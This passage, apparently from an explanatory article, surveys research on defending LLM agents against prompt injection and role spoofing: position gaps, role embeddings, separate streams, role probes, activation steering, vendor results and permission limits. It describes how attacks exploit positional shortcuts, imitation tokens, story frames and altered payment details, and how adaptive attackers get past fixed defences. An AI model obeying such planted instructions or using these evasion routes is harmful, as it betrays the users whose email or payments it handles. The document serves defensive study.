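The training made the model less sensitive to who was speaking. The model apparently learned to ignore a certain kind of sentence wherever it appeared, even when the developer had written it. The test had only 50 prompts, with ten replies to each, but the change in the second row is large.

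Wang and colleagues then built a training set with no attacks in it, so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising what attacks look like. Each of the roughly 2,300 examples paired a system instruction with a user message that could be read as either data or a request. For example, the system message might ask whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's message might ask what would happen if humans lived forever. The model should reply "Hypothetical"; if it starts discussing immortality instead, it has mistaken the data for an instruction.

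After training on these examples, Llama 3 8B resisted attacks better, but it had learned to recognise the types of task that usually came from the system, such as checking grammar, and to carry them out whichever message they appeared in. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training raised its resistance to one set of hijacking attempts from 33% to 72%.

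The improved model used another shortcut, treating the text closest to the beginning as the system's. Putting a few general remarks before the main instruction lowered its success rate, in one test from 100% to below 50%. The researchers got a similar effect by changing only the numbers that mark each token's position, so the meaning of the added remarks can't fully explain the drop. Ye and colleagues later found that gpt-oss-20b also identifies system messages mainly by position.

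Developers could keep adding examples to remove each shortcut they find, but Wang and colleagues expect new ones to appear. They instead put a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. Normally, if the last system token is number k, the first user token is number k + 1. They made it k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512, and kept the order within each message. Every user token then carries some sign of which side of the gap it is on, whereas a role tag marks only the start of a message. The software assigns the position numbers, so nobody can change them by typing text into a prompt.

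With the original training set, the gap raised Llama's resistance to one set of secret-extraction attempts from 33% to 62%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 70% to 92%. It helped less against hijacking attempts, where resistance rose from 33% to 37% on Llama and from 37% to 50% on Gemma. One of Llama's other scores fell from 90% to 85%. The models did about as well as before on ordinary requests.

Wang and colleagues worked with only two roles, in a fixed order. In an agent's conversation, user messages and tool results alternate, and a gap between them would show that the role had changed but not which role came next.

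### Marking every token with its role

A role embedding does identify the role. Before a model processes a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Wu and colleagues, and separately Panickssery and Ackerman, proposed adding a second list that depends on the role:

x = embedding(token) + e(role)

The word "send" then enters the network as different numbers depending on whether it appears in a user's message or a web page. The software chooses e(role), so the wording of a web page can't change it.

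*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each role its own stream of text. The format resembles a table with one column per role. At each step the model reads the rows so far and predicts the next row, so it can write in one column while new text arrives in another. Each column has its own position numbers and its own learned signal, which works like a role embedding. The model can still read across columns, because it needs to see the user's question to answer it.

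To test security, the researchers trained two small base models on the same harmless instructions, with no attacks included, in two formats, a single stream and separate streams for system, user and assistant. On one set of indirect injections, the separate streams cut the attack success rate from 76.0% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 80.7% to 41.9% for Qwen3-4B. In Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a password, attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time on both models.

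A drop of more than 30 points without any security training is promising for the format, but a 42% attack success rate is far too high for an agent with access to someone's email. The attacks all arrived in the user stream and the models had no tool stream, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would stop mistaking a web page for its user, the mistake that role spoofing exploits. Edelman and colleagues also note that the studies of role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams didn't test these defences against imitation special tokens.

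If the new signal, like special tokens, always agrees with the style of the text during training, then training does little to teach a model to rely on the signal over the style. Putting the signal on every token makes it easier to learn, but developers would probably still need training examples in which the signal and the style disagree.

None of these formats protects the persona. A story frame from a real user arrives in the user's stream, correctly marked.

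### Comparing the model's judgement with the facts

The software that runs an agent adds the role tags, so it has a record of who sent each message. Edelman and colleagues built a detector that compares this record with the role the model assigns to the text. The detector flags any part of a tool result that the model represents as the user's words, without having to classify the text as malicious or benign.

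One defence is to ask the model who sent a passage. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, this caught every imitation in the test and raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean conversations. But the extra questions take a lot of computing, and when an attacker expected them, Gemma caught almost none of the imitations and Qwen caught 25%.

A role probe avoids the question by reading the model's activations. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on invented conversations with real role tags and a plausible order of turns, but with random tokens as the content, so a tool result might be forty tokens of gibberish. The probe learned to predict whether each token was part of a tool result.

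Gibberish has no style, so the probe could learn only from how the conversation's real structure affects the model's activations. Ye and colleagues used neutral passages for the same purpose, but those were single messages, whereas the new probe trained on whole conversations. A probe trained on known attacks might learn what those attacks look like.

A detector for agents needs a very low false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages it flags. At a rate of 1%, it would raise ten false alarms for every 1,000 harmless tool results, which an agent might read in a day. Edelman and colleagues therefore compared detectors only at rates from 0% to 1%. Their probe caught more than 99% of imitations on both models with no false positives. It outperformed the best of more than 100 probes based on Ye and colleagues' method, as well as probes trained on examples of attacks.

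The test counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, which is reasonable because the probe is meant to detect confusion, not malice. The probe raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs, but the true rate could still be about 1 in 700. The attacks came from several families that weren't used to train the probe, but no attacker had tuned the text to evade it.

The detector is also limited by design to text whose true role differs from the role the model assigns it. It can't catch an instruction that the model correctly attributes to a web page but obeys anyway, or a story frame that the model correctly attributes to the user.

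### Weaker scores against matched controls

Other internal signals look much less reliable. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compared five of them on a Qwen and a Gemma model, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless texts in the same template. Without the shared template, a detector could score well by recognising the format of the attacks. Overall AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, and no signal was best on both models. A probe for exposure to injections ranked first on Qwen (0.84) and last on Gemma (0.68).

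The signals also differed in which attacks they caught. PIShield, a classifier trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, distinguished failed attacks from harmless text with an AUC of 0.90 on Qwen, but its AUC for successful attacks was only 0.64. An attack obvious enough for the model to detect may also be easy for it to resist, in which case this kind of detector would work best on attacks that would have failed anyway.

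These scores don't contradict the near-perfect result for role spoofing. The study's role measure was how closely text resembled a system message. Comparing user and tool roles would have been meaningless because the untrusted documents were inside the user's message. Some of the attacks were plain orders that didn't impersonate anyone. The two results also use different metrics, as AUC covers every false-positive rate, not only those below 1%. The lower scores are a better guide to how well current probes detect injections in general, and the near-perfect result to how well a specialised probe detects one kind.

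### Weakening instructions as the model reads them

CounterSteer, which Russinovich introduced in September 2026, changes the model's activations for every tool result so that the model is less likely to treat any of the text as an instruction. It does this without trying to detect an attack.

To find the right change for a model, Russinovich compared its activations when it followed an instruction in retrieved text with those when it resisted one, and took the average difference as a direction. The direction then had to pass a two-part causal test on new attacks. Subtracting it had to make the model obey less, and adding it had to make the model obey more. Four of the five models passed both parts. The exception was Gemma 4 31B, which already obeyed every time in this test, so adding the direction couldn't raise the rate.

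While the model reads a tool result, CounterSteer replaces the activations h at each token, in a few chosen layers, with:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is the typical spread of activations along it, and α sets the strength. The double bars mean length. Suppose h had only two numbers, (3, 4), so its length is 5, and ασd were (3, 0). Subtracting ασd leaves (0, 4), and rescaling that to length 5 gives (0, 5), which has no component along d.

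These are the results on AgentDojo:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CounterSteer | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The last column matters as much as the others. In a separate comparison on gpt-oss-20b, a text filter called PIGuard cut attack success from 48.3% to 1.1%, but the agent kept only 58.2% of its normal performance. Marking untrusted text with delimiters kept 92.5% of performance but left attack success at 42.0%.

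On gpt-oss-20b, every attack that still succeeded against CounterSteer came in a task where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. An agent that obeys the document then hasn't necessarily confused roles, and Russinovich treats these cases as outside the method's scope.

A more serious gap is that CounterSteer reduces but doesn't reliably stop attacks that alter a detail of something the user wants, such as the account number in a payment. Russinovich's probes could predict the model's decision only as the model wrote the altered value, long after it had read the tool result.

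The method also makes tool results harder for the model to use. When Russinovich put test questions inside a tool result, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points and its score for following detailed instructions fell by 15.2. The second drop is unsurprising, since the method is meant to make text in tool results seem less like an instruction.

CounterSteer never edits the user's own messages, so it doesn't protect against a story frame typed into a chat. The closest equivalent for protecting the persona is activation capping, which limits how far a model can move from the Assistant.

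### What developers say they deploy

Developers combine several defences. According to Edelman and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 5 describes probes that read the model's activations to detect and flag injected instructions. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, has said that the attack success rate "drops to ~0" when these probes work alongside the model's training and Auto Mode, a feature of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. His remark doesn't show how much each defence contributes.

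The Decoder reports that attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

Progress against prompt injection may not extend to personas. NeuralTrust, a security company, reads the Opus 5 system card as showing a large improvement against prompt injection but greater susceptibility to requests presented as fiction or role-play. This is a vendor's summary without figures, but it fits the distinction between the two inferences. There is no reason to expect a probe for planted instructions to flag a user's request for a story.

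Protection against harmful requests also depends on the product. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled such requests better on the company's chat service, claude.ai, than for developers who supplied no system prompt, because claude.ai's system prompt contains safety instructions. According to NeuralTrust, Anthropic advises those developers to add comparable safeguards.

### Why fixed tests overstate safety

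The model trained by Guo and colleagues scored perfectly on the internal injection test. But that test uses a fixed set of attacks, and a model that resists all of them can still be vulnerable to a real attacker, who can see what failed and try something else.

A success rate means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts and the kind of product. Even without new ideas, an attacker can try again. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

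Attackers who adapt after each failure still sometimes get past the newest defences. People succeeded on 11.7% of tasks against Guo and colleagues' newly trained model, and an automated attacker succeeded 17.5% and 18.8% of the time against two models with CounterSteer.

Fixed tests can also make a useful defence look ineffective. Guo and colleagues tried an output monitor, which checks each finished reply against the instruction hierarchy. Extra safeguards of this kind did little for the newly trained model on fixed attacks, and some made it worse, but the monitor helped against attackers who adapted. Because a monitor examines the reply, it can catch a broken rule whether a new persona or a false speaker caused it, as long as the monitor's instructions include that rule.

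### Limits on what an agent may do

Limits on a model's permissions reduce the harm from an attack that has already succeeded. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model recognising the attack.

An agent that summarises web pages doesn't need a tool for sending messages. If its software doesn't provide one, the agent can't follow a planted instruction to email someone, though the instruction can still spoil the summary. An agent that pays bills needs more power, but its software can restrict it to payees the user has already approved and set a maximum amount.

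Wallace and colleagues compare the problem to early computing, when operating systems introduced privilege levels to limit what each program could access. They suggest, among other safeguards, asking users to approve or deny certain actions. This works only if users read what they approve, and someone who sees fifty requests a day may stop reading. The request should also show the real recipient and amount, taken from the action itself, because a fooled model may repeat its mistake when it describes the action.

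More elaborate systems track where information came from. Russinovich describes one called ROPE, which guards sensitive details such as an account number by accepting them only from the user or a source the user named. This addresses the altered details that CounterSteer handles poorly, and Russinovich recommends using the two kinds of defence together, although he didn't test the combination. However, the software has to trace each value through the whole task, and it can't verify that a document the user named is trustworthy.

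Permission limits apply equally to an agent that has mistaken a web page for its user and to one that has taken on a reckless character, because they depend only on the action the agent attempts. They don't restrict what a model writes, so they can't stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice in character. They also help least where an agent's job is broadest. An assistant that reads and answers strangers' emails, for example, must have the access and the ability to send messages that an attacker would want.
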